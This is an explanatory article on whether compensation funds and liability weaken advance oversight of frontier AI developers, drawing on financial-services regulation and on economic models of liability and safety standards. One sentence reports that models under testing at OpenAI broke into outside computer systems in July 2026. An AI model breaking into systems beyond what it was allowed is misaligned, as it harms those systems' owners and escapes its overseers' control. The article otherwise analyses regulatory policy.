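# Do compensation schemes and liability weaken advance oversight of AI developers?

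## What is claimed and how it could be tested

Governments can supervise dangerous activities in advance, by setting standards, sending inspectors or issuing licences, or they can ensure that victims are compensated afterwards, through the courts, a compensation fund or an ombudsman. Most hazardous industries are subject to some mixture of the two. The mixture for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models is not yet settled, and one objection to relying on compensation is that it may weaken the will to supervise in advance.

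*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company that releases a powerful model without checking how criminals might misuse it. Within months, somebody uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The paper uses this case to explain how American courts might hold the developer responsible. Even if they did, and every victim were paid in full, no official would have examined the model before release, and nothing would oblige anyone to examine the next one. Yet the victims may feel that the system worked, and a legislator drafting a testing requirement may feel the same and shelve the draft.

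In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counted at least four breaches and asked who should pay when models go wrong.

### Paying after the harm

An ex-post remedy applies after harm has occurred, such as a damages claim, a payment from a compensation fund or an ombudsman's award. These three differ in who pays, who decides and, most importantly, how much they affect the firm at fault.

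Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. Under negligence, a firm owes money only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it owes money however careful it was. American law reserves strict liability for activities like blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously risky even when everyone takes care. In principle, a court decides the claim and the firm or its insurer pays. In practice, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment, and a claim that reaches judgment can take years or even decades. People have nonetheless begun to sue AI companies. DT Next's 2026 editorial *Product liability* mentions a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

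A compensation fund uses levies, premiums or taxes to pay victims without requiring them to win a lawsuit. The firm at fault may pay nothing, because it has often gone bankrupt by the time the fund pays, and its surviving competitors pay instead. Australia's Compensation Scheme of Last Resort works this way for customers of financial firms. Australian Treasury's *Consultation on options to apply a special levy* (2025) put expected claims over personal financial advice at A$67.3 million for 2025–26. The scheme could ordinarily collect at most A$20 million from advisers, so the minister had to consider a special levy for the rest. For AI, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposed guarantee schemes based on ideas from financial regulation, since courts may struggle to assign blame for harm that nobody could foresee.

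An ombudsman is an independent body that decides individual complaints and can recommend or order redress. The firm named in the complaint normally pays any award, so the award affects it much as a small court judgment would, but without most of the legal costs. Britain has both an ombudsman and a compensation fund for financial services. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) reports that the ombudsman had upheld 62% of mis-selling complaints since April 2013, and that the fund had paid £898 million over five years to customers of firms that no longer existed.

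These remedies often come in sequence. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, shows this in a diagram that starts with compliance checks to catch bad advice early. If the checks fail, the firm pays the customer, either on its own initiative or because an ombudsman or court orders it to. If the firm cannot pay, the money comes from a levy on other firms. The compliance checks are a form of ex-ante oversight, which means supervision before harm occurs, through standards, testing, inspection, audits, licences or approval.

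The line between compensation and advance oversight is not always clear. An ombudsman who decides enough similar complaints in the same way shows an industry what a practice will cost, which is close to making a rule. Insurance Journal's *Regulators Are Harming UK as a Financial Center, Lords Warn* (2025) reported that a House of Lords committee objected to this after large awards over car loans. The committee wanted the financial ombudsman to deliver swift redress and stop acting as a "quasi-regulator". A fine for skipping a required safety test comes after the offence but possibly before any damage. Such a fine belongs with oversight because it is pre-harm enforcement, the power to sue, fine or stop a firm for unsafe conduct before any damage has occurred.

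### Checking before release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Pre-deployment oversight is ex-ante oversight of such a model before release, or before wide use inside the company. Its several forms require very different amounts of work from the state.

Testing means probing a model for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack software that works, and for ways around its safeguards. Developers do much of this voluntarily, but it becomes oversight only when a law requires it or officials run the tests themselves. In a published safety plan, a developer commits to particular tests and precautions. If the law makes the plan binding, officials can enforce those commitments without having to write technical standards. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised.

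Licensing is the strictest form of advance oversight because a company may not proceed until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval twice, before development and again before deployment. The earlier approval matters because a check at release would have come too late for the July 2026 breaches. But regulators would have to decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree, argues the Institute for Law & AI in a comparison of AI with prescription drugs, whereas liability doesn't require such agreement in advance.

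A legislature can weaken oversight without abolishing it, for example by requiring only a published plan when it would otherwise have required a licence. It can also link oversight and remedy through a safe harbor, which protects firms from some liability if they meet a stated condition, such as passing an audit. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this protection tends to remove firms' reason to do more than the condition requires.

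### The claim, and three questions inside it

The concern that compensation could weaken supervision has already been raised in Australian finance. Australian Treasury's *Review of compensation arrangements for consumers of financial services* records that the government commissioned Richard St John to consider whether the country needed a statutory compensation scheme, as part of the financial advice reforms it announced in April 2010. His 2012 report advised against one for the time being, partly because he thought a fund could introduce "an element of regulatory moral hazard" by reducing the incentive for stringent regulation.

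Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, an insured householder might leave the door unlocked. St John applied the idea to the supervisor rather than the insured. *Last Resort Compensation Scheme*, a note that Professor Pamela Hanrahan wrote for the Financial Services Council, an industry body, in February 2017, described two ways a supervisor might take less care. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, might set lower thresholds for firms, or be less rigorous in enforcing their duty to be able to pay compensation.

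Put generally, the claim is that where victims can count on a remedy, governments supervise the activity less in advance than they would have done without that remedy. This is crowding out, one form of control causing less of another. The opposite, crowding in, is one form of control causing more of another. The claim bundles together questions that need separate answers:

1. Does a remedy reduce the care that firms take?
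2. Does it reduce an agency's monitoring and sanctions?
3. Does it reduce legislators' willingness to enact ex-ante powers?

Only the second and third concern weakened oversight. The first concerns how much oversight the public needs. For example, *Mitigating Moral Hazard* (2013), guidance from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), explains that protected depositors stop watching their bank, which then has reason to take bigger risks unless regulation restrains it. If the number of inspectors stays the same, oversight has not weakened, but the inspectors have more to do. Liability can reduce the need for oversight, since a firm that fears a large judgment may take more care. But Van der Merwe and colleagues note that fear of lawsuits could also discourage developers from investigating or recording their models' risks, which would leave inspectors with less to read even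 if they worked as hard as before.

Official bodies have mixed these questions up. A later Australian review took submissions on whether a fund would cause moral hazard, and Australian Treasury's *Supplementary Final Report* (2017) set them out in a table of who might behave differently, with a row for ASIC. The review panel concluded that the evidence did not substantiate the concern, but its reasons deal only with firms and consumers. One reason was that a firm without proper compensation arrangements would be breaking the law and could face action from ASIC. This assumes that ASIC would enforce the law vigorously, which was the point in dispute. The panel's finding is a fair answer to the first question but does not address the second.

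Consumer groups had disputed the regulatory version in their *Submission to the Review of compensation arrangements for consumers of financial services* (2012). They objected that St John cited no evidence, and saw no reason why Parliament, the government or ASIC should neglect their duties merely because a fund existed. They also argued that a fund could strengthen oversight, because firms that pay a levy whenever a competitor collapses have a financial reason to press for tighter rules on shaky competitors. ifa's *Last resort scheme will aid ASIC inaction* (2017) reported that Shane Tregillis, then Australia's chief financial ombudsman, gave Hanrahan much the same reply at a conference in July 2017.

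Hanrahan's note contains a partial answer. Law societies and accountancy bodies have some control over who may practise, so their members can reduce the risks they jointly insure. Financial firms in Australia had no such control and would pay for lapses by ASIC that they could not prevent. The disagreement is therefore about whether annoyed levy-payers can put effective pressure on the regulator. Neither side offered data, and both had a stake, since one represented firms that would pay the levy and the other represented customers who would receive money from the fund.

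### Doing the same job is not the same as displacing

Much of the writing on this subject asks whether remedies and oversight are "substitutes", a word that can mean two different things. It may mean that the two can do the same job, so a society with more of one needs less of the other. It may also mean that adopting one causes a society to have less of the other.

Economists have mostly studied how best to combine liability and regulation, as in Steven Shavell's comparison of the two. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that negligence liability alone is inefficient when there is uncertainty, and that adding a safety standard can correct this. When both are used, the efficient standard is lower than it would be without liability. This result describes the best mixture but doesn't predict which mixture a parliament will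 choose once it has liability.

The legal debate on AI also consists of recommendations, which politicians can ignore. Van der Merwe and colleagues hold that liability can complement regulation but cannot adequately replace it. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would make liability the key regulatory mechanism. Liability could displace testing even if it is a very poor substitute, if enough legislators believe that lawsuits are sufficient. A cautious legislature could also enact both, even if they were near-perfect substitutes.

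The result in Kolstad and colleagues implies that lowering a standard after a liability reform may be a sensible adjustment rather than neglect. A study that measures only a decline in oversight therefore has not established that protection got worse.

### What would count as evidence

To test the causal claim, a researcher needs a place where a remedy arrived or changed on a known date, a similar place where it did not, and a measure of oversight in both. For agencies the measure might be inspections, staff, licence refusals or fines. For legislatures it would be the powers that bills propose and statutes grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state creates a fund and its inspections fall from 100 a year to 80, while inspections in a neighbouring state without a fund fall from 100 to 90. The effect to attribute to the fund is not the whole drop of 20 but the difference between the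 two changes:

(80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10

Even that figure is reliable only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the remedy made firms safer, inspectors may have had less reason to visit, so a fall in inspections could reflect firms' greater care rather than less effort by the agency. Fines are even harder to interpret, because they can fall because officials are doing less or because firms are complying more.

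In 2012, before the last-resort compensation scheme existed, St John described Australian regulation of advisers' ability to pay as relatively light-handed. Hanrahan found that by early 2017, still before the scheme began, ASIC had not updated its two guides on firms' insurance to reflect St John's recommendations. Someone who looked only at the years since the scheme began, and found a relaxed regulator, could easily blame the scheme for an approach that predates it.

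The most serious problem is common causes. A scandal or disaster tends to create demand for both compensation and regulation, so the two arrive together without either having caused the other. In December 2025 the Australian Treasury announced a special levy of A$47.3 million for the compensation scheme, after financial collapses had prompted extra claims. The same statement included planned reforms to protect people who switch retirement savings (Australian Treasury, 2025). *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the package that followed, limited the scheme's payments on later claims to actual losses and promised support for ASIC's work on fees taken from retirement savings. A careless reader could conclude from the first announcement that larger compensation funds lead to more regulation, and draw the opposite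 conclusion from the second.

A shared cause can also produce the opposite pattern. A government that dislikes regulators may prefer to leave matters to the courts, and its politics would then explain both the lawsuits and the lack of inspectors. Influence could also run from oversight to remedy. In the European Union, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* recounts, policy began with liability reform and moved to compliance rules that apply in advance, and the proposed AI Liability Directive never became law.

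For frontier AI, the third question is more pressing than the other question about oversight. An agency cannot cut back on inspections that no law yet requires, so for now crowding out would mostly appear in the powers that legislators leave out of their bills.

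## Economic models of firms facing liability and regulation

Economists have closely studied how legal remedies affect the care that firms take. In their models, a firm spends money on safety only if doing so avoids a larger expense. Liability can create that larger expense, since a careless firm expects to pay more in damages. A safety standard works differently, because a firm must meet it to operate. Economists usually look for the arrangement that minimizes the total cost of precautions and accidents.

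### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Either liability or regulation can have the advantage, depending on who knows more about the risk. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard. No authority could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide and charge him for any damage. But if assessing a danger takes medical or ecological expertise, a regulator may understand it better than the firms do, which favours setting standards.

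Regulation is favoured over liability when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that does not influence its decisions. Regulation is also favoured when injured people are unlikely to sue. Someone with lung cancer may be unable to prove that the workplace caused it, or the damage may be spread across so many people that each loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

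Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even in years without accidents. This advantage is largest when accidents are rare. Each claim is expensive, however, and Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that legal and other costs are at least as large as the amount victims receive.

### A precaution the firm skips

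Suppose an AI developer's product might cause $10 billion of damage. Without a certain precaution the probability is 1%, and with it 0.2%. The precaution costs $30 million. (All these numbers are invented.) Its expected benefit to society is

(1% − 0.2%) × $10 billion = $80 million,

so the developer ought to take it. Now suppose that the developer is strictly liable, that victims always sue, and that it has $2 billion in assets. In an accident it would lose $2 billion and go bankrupt. The precaution therefore saves it only

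(1% − 0.2%) × $2 billion = $16 million,

and it keeps its $30 million. Liability is enough to change its mind only if its assets exceed $30 million ÷ 0.8%, or $3.75 billion.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms can be judgment-proof as well as individuals. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, doubt that the problem explains much actual regulation, since governments often regulate large corporations with ample resources and access to insurance. But even a firm with $2 billion could cause more damage than it can pay for, so the objection loses force as the possible damage grows.

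A low chance of being sued further weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. If the developer had $5 billion but victims would sue only half the time, the precaution would save it $20 million, still too little to justify the expense. Courts can sometimes correct for this by raising damages. Shavell shows that if only half of injurers face a claim, doubling the award restores the incentive. Doubling would not help here, because a $10 billion award already takes everything the developer has.

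Judgment-proof parties, whose assets are less than the harm they might do, also engage in harmful activities too often (Shavell 2005). Suppose the $2 billion developer would earn $40 million from the product and nobody else would benefit. Releasing it with the precaution would cost society $50 million ($30 million for the precaution and $20 million in remaining expected harm), so it would be better not to release it. The developer releases it anyway, without the precaution, because its own expected loss is only $20 million.

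One response is to require a minimum level of assets. A threshold of $3.75 billion would ensure that every firm allowed to operate took the precaution, at least if victims always sued. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules may also shut out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance avoids some of this exclusion, but whether it makes firms more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. Compensation funds have the same problem.

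### Adding a compensation fund

Suppose the government now replaces lawsuits with a fund that pays all victims in full. Twenty identical developers finance it, each paying a fixed levy regardless of what it does. The precaution no longer saves a developer any money. Before the fund existed, a developer afraid of losing its $2 billion would still have taken an equally effective precaution that cost only $10 million. With the fund in place, it skips that precaution too.

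The result is nearly as bad if the levy divides the expected claims equally. When no developer takes the $30 million precaution, each pays $100 million. If one takes it, expected claims fall by $80 million, but that saving is shared among all twenty, so the developer has spent $30 million to cut its own levy by $4 million. If all twenty took it, each would pay $50 million in total, $30 million for the precaution and $20 million for the levy. They would therefore all gain from a rule requiring everyone to take the precaution. This gives some support to the Australian consumer groups' argument that levy-payers will press for tighter rules, although each might also leave the lobbying to the other nineteen.

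A last-resort fund, which pays only what a bankrupt firm cannot, leaves liability in place. The developer still stands to lose $2 billion, so the precaution is still worth $16 million to the developer, which still skips it. The fund helps victims without making the developer more careless. This conclusion is most secure when the victims have no dealings with the firm. Shavell observes that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one. A fund that protects those customers could weaken this pressure on the firm.

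A levy can fully restore the incentive to take precautions if the fund charges each developer its own expected claims. The levy is then $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, so the developer spends $30 million to save $80 million. Its limited assets no longer weaken the incentive, because it pays expected claims in advance rather than the full damages after a disaster.

Shavell derives the equivalent result for liability insurance. Write *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident and *h* for the harm. If the insurer can observe care, it charges a premium of *p(x)h*, and a fully insured firm chooses *x* to minimise

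*x* + *p(x)h*,

which is exactly the cost to society. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover creates severe moral hazard. Insurers then typically sell only partial cover, which leaves the firm with some reason to be careful, though usually not enough.

The fund can change the developer's decision without pricing risk perfectly. In the example, any discount above $30 million would be enough, so the fund could recognise less than half of the true reduction in risk. But it must be able to tell which developers took the precaution, so it has to examine them before anything goes wrong, which is part of an inspector's job.

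### A standard and liability together

Firms in dangerous industries usually face both lawsuits and regulation, and Shavell's formal model shows why this can be sensible. In the model, firms differ in how much harm they could cause. Each firm knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across firms, so it has to set a single standard for all of them. Under regulation alone, the best standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average danger, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Under liability alone, more dangerous firms take more care (up to the limit of their assets), but almost all firms take less than they should.

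When a regulator's safety standard operates alongside liability, the standard sets a minimum and liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. Because those firms will exceed the minimum anyway, the regulator can lower it a little and spare the safest firms some needless expense.

Shavell illustrates this with firms that could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives the best standard when the firms can also be held liable.

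| Each firm's assets | Chance of suit after harm | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risks. When the threat of liability is weak enough, no firm does more than the standard requires, and the regulator has no reason to lower the standard. Adding lawsuits to regulation then does not improve safety, though victims might still value the money.

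Shavell also considers a part of the danger that only the regulator understands. Firms guess that it adds $10,000 to the harm they could cause. With the assets and chance of suit in the table's top row, the best standard alongside liability is again $70 if that guess is right, but $81 if the true figure is $20,000. The standard is higher in the second case because firms that underestimate a danger also underestimate what they might have to pay. Regulators who believe that an industry is overconfident should therefore be slower to relax their standards because of liability.

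### When firms cannot tell what courts will demand

Kolstad and colleagues give a different reason for a lower standard. In their model, firms can pay damages and victims always sue, but the courts apply negligence, and a firm cannot know in advance how much care a court will consider reasonable.

Uncertainty about whether a firm will be held liable has two opposing effects on how much care it takes, according to a 1987 working paper by Kolstad and colleagues. A firm that might escape liability doesn't count the full cost of an accident, so it takes less care. But a little more care also improves its chance of escaping liability, which benefits the firm beyond the reduction in accidents, so it takes more. Firms tend to be too careful when the uncertainty is small and not careful enough when it is large. The paper's example of large uncertainty is a new technology, genetic engineering, where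 courts had few precedents and scientists disagreed about the danger.

A regulatory minimum helps in the second case by changing what firms expect from courts. Suppose there are four levels of care, and a firm thinks a court is equally likely to demand any of them. If the firm chooses level 2, it will be liable if the court demands 3 or 4, a 50% chance. Moving up to level 3 cuts that to 25%. Now suppose a regulator forbids anything below level 2, and the firm concludes that no court will accept level 1 either. With three possibilities left, the chance of liability is about 67% at level 2 and 33% at level 3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 now cuts the chance by about 33 percentage points instead of 25, so the firm has more reason to exceed the regulatory minimum.

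The regulator can induce exactly the right amount of care by setting the minimum at a carefully chosen level below that amount. But if firms are already too careful, any minimum that changes their expectations makes matters worse. The result also assumes that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly.

Much depends on how the firm revises its beliefs, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the firm spreads the probability of level 1 evenly over the other three. It might instead expect a court that would have accepted level 1 to adopt the regulator's level 2. Its exposure at level 2 would then remain 50%, so the rule would give it no new reason to exceed that level, and the case for a lower standard would be much weaker.

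Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper by Kolstad and colleagues, found a gap in its mathematics. The paper multiplies the firm's chance of being liable by the average harm across all accidents, but it should use the average across cases in which the court finds the firm liable. The two averages can differ because a court may demand more care when the damage was severe. Ewerhart and Schmitz show that the argument works if courts base damages on the harm expected beforehand rather than the actual loss, and if the probability of an accident does not depend on the same uncertain factor that shapes the court's view. They call these conditions mild, but the first departs from ordinary practice, since damages normally aim to cover what the victim actually lost.

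### Rich firms, poor firms and partial compensation

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raises a more basic objection to both models. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a regulator acting alone could achieve the ideal level of care, so it is unclear why liability is needed. In Shavell's, the benefit of combining liability with regulation depends on courts repeatedly setting damages too low to make up for the injurers who escape suit.

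Schmitz shows that combining liability with a safety standard would never help if courts corrected that error and all firms had the same wealth. If the firms could pay for the harm they might cause, liability would already lead them to take the right amount of care, and a standard could only make them spend too much on it. If they could not, a standard high enough to improve their care would require more than liability could induce, so liability would have no further effect.

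Combining liability with regulation becomes useful again when firms differ in wealth. If the developer with $2 billion has a competitor with $6 billion, liability alone is enough to make the competitor take the precaution, because doing so saves it $48 million, but the poorer developer needs a rule. In Schmitz's model, the combination is best if there are enough poor firms, and the best standard is then lower than under regulation alone, as in the other models. It is a compromise between the strict standard that suits poor firms and having no standard, which would suit rich firms. A regulator that could observe wealth would do better by applying the strict standard only to poor firms, though Schmitz recognises that this unequal treatment might be unacceptable.

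Differences in wealth among firms seem a stronger reason to use both liability and regulation than a mistake that courts never learn to correct. When firms differ in wealth, a lower regulatory standard reduces care among those that liability fails to influence.

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, study accidents in which money cannot fully compensate the victim, such as those causing death or serious injury, and in which victims can affect their own exposure to risk. Under these conditions, negligence liability alone is inefficient. Regulation can help by supporting a higher and more efficient standard of negligence, so the two are complements in the strong sense that having one makes it possible to have more of the other. The regulatory standard should still be lower than the one courts apply. This fits the common legal position that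 breaking a safety rule counts as negligence, but obeying it does not prove that a firm was careful enough.

### Is a lower standard weaker oversight?

When regulators lower a standard because liability is stronger, liability literally crowds out regulation, but society need not be worse off. In the model by Kolstad and colleagues, firms take exactly the right amount of care under the lower standard. In Shavell's model, the safest firms take less care than they would under regulation alone, but their savings outweigh the added harm.

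Shavell's argument for a lower standard works only if liability makes some firms exceed it. A regulator could check this with inspection records it already has. If every firm does only the minimum, liability isn't making up the difference and the standard should go back up. The test is imperfect because firms may also exceed a standard to protect their reputation.

These models don't justify reducing inspections after a liability reform. They assume that firms meet whatever standard is set, and checking compliance with a modest standard can take as many inspectors as checking compliance with a strict one.

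In these models, compensating victims does not by itself justify a lower regulatory standard, such as less testing. The regulator can lower the standard only because firms fear having to pay for harm, and a fund with a fixed levy creates no such fear. If the fund replaces liability, the standard should rise. In the top row of Shavell's example, the best standard would go from $70 to $86.12, because there would be no liability to supplement regulation.

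### Regulation as a replacement for lawsuits

The models so far treat liability as too weak. Schwartzstein and Shleifer examine what happens when firms have reason to fear mistakes by courts. Suppose a power plant with a safe design would bring its owner $15 million and society $50 million. If the plant has an accident, a court may wrongly decide that the design was unsafe and needed extra precautions, and the owner expects such errors to cost it $20 million. The owner therefore doesn't build the plant, and society loses the $50 million benefit.

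A regulator can prevent this by examining the design beforehand and certifying it as safe, which reduces or removes the owner's liability. If regulators never certified an unsafe design, the best policy would be to remove liability entirely. Because regulators do make mistakes, Schwartzstein and Shleifer's recommendation depends on whether an unsafe plant that takes no precautions is still better for society than no plant. If it is, certified firms should have complete protection from liability. If not, victims should still be able to sue them, but for smaller sums.

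They suggest that complete protection might make sense for some very beneficial drugs but not for cars or aeroplanes. American law divides the cases differently. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks lawsuits over its safety, and in 2009 that approval of a drug does not.

This is crowding out in reverse, since more oversight leads to less liability, and it is the best theoretical case for a safe harbor. For an AI developer, the test would be whether a dangerous model released without precautions would still do more good than harm. A model that might cause a catastrophe could easily fail that test, and complete protection would then be a mistake. The theory also leaves out the judgment-proof problem, even though a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has less to fear from a court's error.

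### What a planner would do, and what agencies do

These models and the model of AI by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles all describe what a well-meaning planner should do. An agency that follows them will lower its standards when liability is strong and keep them when victims can be compensated only from a fund financed by a flat levy, but a real agency might do neither.

Shavell tentatively suggests that societies' actual choices between liability and regulation resemble the ideal ones. Societies leave falling trees and collisions on the pavement mostly to the courts, and regulate drugs, explosives and nuclear power, where harm could exceed any firm's assets or be hard to trace. This resemblance comes from comparing different activities, so it does not show that officials lower a standard when liability becomes stronger, or that they lower it by the right amount. Governments might also have regulated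 the same activities because disasters frightened voters. Shavell warns against reading too much into the pattern, since interest groups influence the choices too.

These models leave out the pressure on officials to defend their budgets and avoid blame. Schwartzstein and Shleifer explicitly omit the incentives of those who enforce the law, and Kolstad and colleagues assume that enforcement never fails. Whether an agency inspects less once victims can expect compensation depends on those incentives and on how enforcement can fail, so answering that question requires a model in which officials choose how hard to work.

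## Models of how regulators and legislators respond to remedies

Economists' models of enforcement give regulators different aims. Pemberton (2009), in *Citizen suits and reputation costs in a model of limited enforcement*, a master's essay on environmental law, found four in the literature: maximising firms' compliance, minimising environmental damage, minimising the regulator's own costs, and minimising the combined cost of enforcement and pollution control. Paying victims afterwards does not by itself change compliance, damage or any of these costs. A regulator with any of these aims would therefore have no reason to relax oversight when a compensation fund opens, unless the fund also changed how firms behave.

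Compensation weakens oversight only if officials have other motives or the remedy interferes with their work. This could happen in four ways. Officials may see less uncompensated harm and conclude that there is less to prevent. Staff may handle complaints instead of carrying out inspections. Legislators may leave enforcement to the courts instead of funding an agency. Firms may cite the remedy as a reason not to give regulators new powers. Compensation can also strengthen oversight, because claims can reveal risks that inspectors had missed and whoever pays into the fund wants losses prevented.

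### An agency that counts only unpaid losses

Officials may judge their work by the hardship reported in newspapers or to the minister. People who lose their savings and then get them back are less likely to complain, so a compensation fund can make a dangerous industry look safer than it is.

A small model, invented for this reference, shows how much this could matter. An agency chooses an inspection intensity *s*, from 0 (no inspections) to 1 (complete coverage). Without inspections, the industry would cause an expected loss of *L* each year, and inspections prevent a share *s* of it. Inspecting costs *ks*²/2, so each extra step costs more than the one before. The agency minimises

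(1 − *s*)*L* + *ks*²/2.

It adds inspections until a little more inspection would cost as much as it saves, which happens at *s* = *L*/*k*. If *L* is $100 million and *k* is $200 million, *s* is 0.5.

Suppose a fund financed by other firms pays 60% of the losses, and the agency counts only the remaining $40 million. Inspection intensity *s* falls to 40/200, or 0.2. If the agency's own government finances the fund instead, and officials treat that money as a loss, the agency counts the full $100 million again and *s* returns to 0.5.

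Claims can also make inspection cheaper. A fund that handles thousands of claims can identify which firms and products cause trouble, and inspectors with access to its files can check those first. If this halves *k*, then *s* is 40/100, or 0.4, even though the agency still ignores the losses that the fund covers. To return *s* to 0.5, the data would have to cut *k* by 60%, the same as the share of losses that the fund pays.

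The table also includes a case in which complaints take up inspectors' time and raise *k* by a quarter. The last column is the sum of the cost of inspection and all remaining losses, whoever bears them.

| Situation | Loss the agency counts | *k* | *s* | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | $100 million | $200 million | 0.5 | $75 million |
| Fund pays 60%, and the agency ignores what it pays | $40 million | $200 million | 0.2 | $84 million |
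| The agency's own government pays the fund | $100 million | $200 million | 0.5 | $75 million |
| Claims data halve *k*, and the agency ignores what the fund pays | $40 million | $100 million | 0.4 | $68 million |
| Complaints raise *k*, and the agency counts every loss | $100 million | $250 million | 0.4 | $80 million |

Whether the fund reduces inspections depends on who pays for it and what the agency learns from the claims. The number of inspections is also a poor guide to whether society is better off. Intensity falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in both of the last two rows, but society gains $7 million in one and loses $5 million in the other. Even the $7 million gain is smaller than it could be, because with *k* at $100 million, an agency that counted every loss would inspect everything and the total cost would fall to $50 million.

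The assumption that a government-funded scheme restores the agency's incentive is optimistic, because the money would usually come from the treasury rather than the agency's budget, and the bill may arrive after the responsible officials have left. The incentive is more reliable if the agency has to account for the payments, for example by explaining each large one to the finance ministry. When firms pay through a levy, their wish to prevent losses affects the agency only if they lobby for more inspections, a point on which Hanrahan and the Australian consumer groups disagreed.

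### Complaints that use up the budget

Pemberton's own model shows how legal challenges could reduce monitoring by a regulator that is as keen as ever. The regulator has a fixed budget *B* and monitors a share *α* of an industry. Covering the whole industry would cost *M* for monitoring and *E* for enforcement. Citizens can sue the regulator for being too lenient, and defending those suits costs *V*. The regulator must therefore satisfy

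*α*(*M* + *E* + *V*) ≤ *B*.

Suppose *B* is $10 million and *M* and *E* together come to $20 million. Without lawsuits, the regulator can cover half the industry. If *V* is $5 million and enforcement spending per firm stays the same, it can cover only 40%. (These figures are invented too.)

In this model, citizens sue whenever the regulator monitors, however well the industry behaves, so the regulator cannot prevent a lawsuit by working harder. This assumption may overstate the drain on the regulator's budget. If citizens sued only lax regulators, the threat might encourage officials to do more, and Pemberton accepts that a successful suit can shame a regulator into improving. A trial may also embarrass the polluter, which gives firms a reason to comply whatever the regulator's budget.

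The same drain can occur when citizens sue polluters directly. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, points out that the agency must then let the case proceed or bring its own. Private plaintiffs can therefore change an agency's priorities without meaning to. American environmental suits, for example, have been concentrated in the mid-Atlantic states, with few in the west. An agency that regularly took over such cases might do as much work as before but neglect the places where few people sue.

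A compensation scheme does not take inspectors away from the regulator if an ombudsman with separate staff and funding runs it. The risk is greatest where the same body handles complaints and carries out inspections, because its staff may answer waiting complainants first and put off inspections that no firm is waiting for.

### Relying on other people's lawsuits

Almost every major American environmental law since 1970 has allowed private citizens to sue polluters that break it. In these citizen suits, a court can order the polluter to stop and to pay a fine, but the fine goes to the Treasury rather than to the plaintiff, who would receive the money in an ordinary damages claim. The suits are closer to private enforcement before harm occurs than to compensation, so findings about them may not apply to compensation funds.

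Langpap (2007), in *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits*, modelled how a regulator would respond to citizen suits. As Pemberton describes the model, the regulator moves first and decides how likely it is to punish a firm that breaks the law. The firm then decides how much to spend on reducing pollution. If the firm breaks the law and the regulator does nothing, a citizens' group can sue, spending as much on the case as it thinks worthwhile. The regulator takes all this into account when it makes its initial decision.

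The result depends on the expected penalty from a citizen suit, which is the likely penalty multiplied by the chance that the polluter has to pay it. The regulator uses its enforcement power fully when the expected penalty is low and relies more on citizens as it rises.

Citizen suits crowd out official enforcement in Langpap's model, but the regulator has good intentions. It wants to minimise the combined cost of enforcement and pollution control, and it leaves cases to citizens when that is cheaper. Whether this is efficient depends partly on what each side's enforcement costs and on how private suits affect the cost of inspections. Langpap concludes that citizen suits may reduce costs to society in practice, as long as cheap official action, such as administrative proceedings, doesn't block them. Pemberton adds that the environment can end up worse off if the regulator could have influenced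 the polluter more efficiently than the citizens did.

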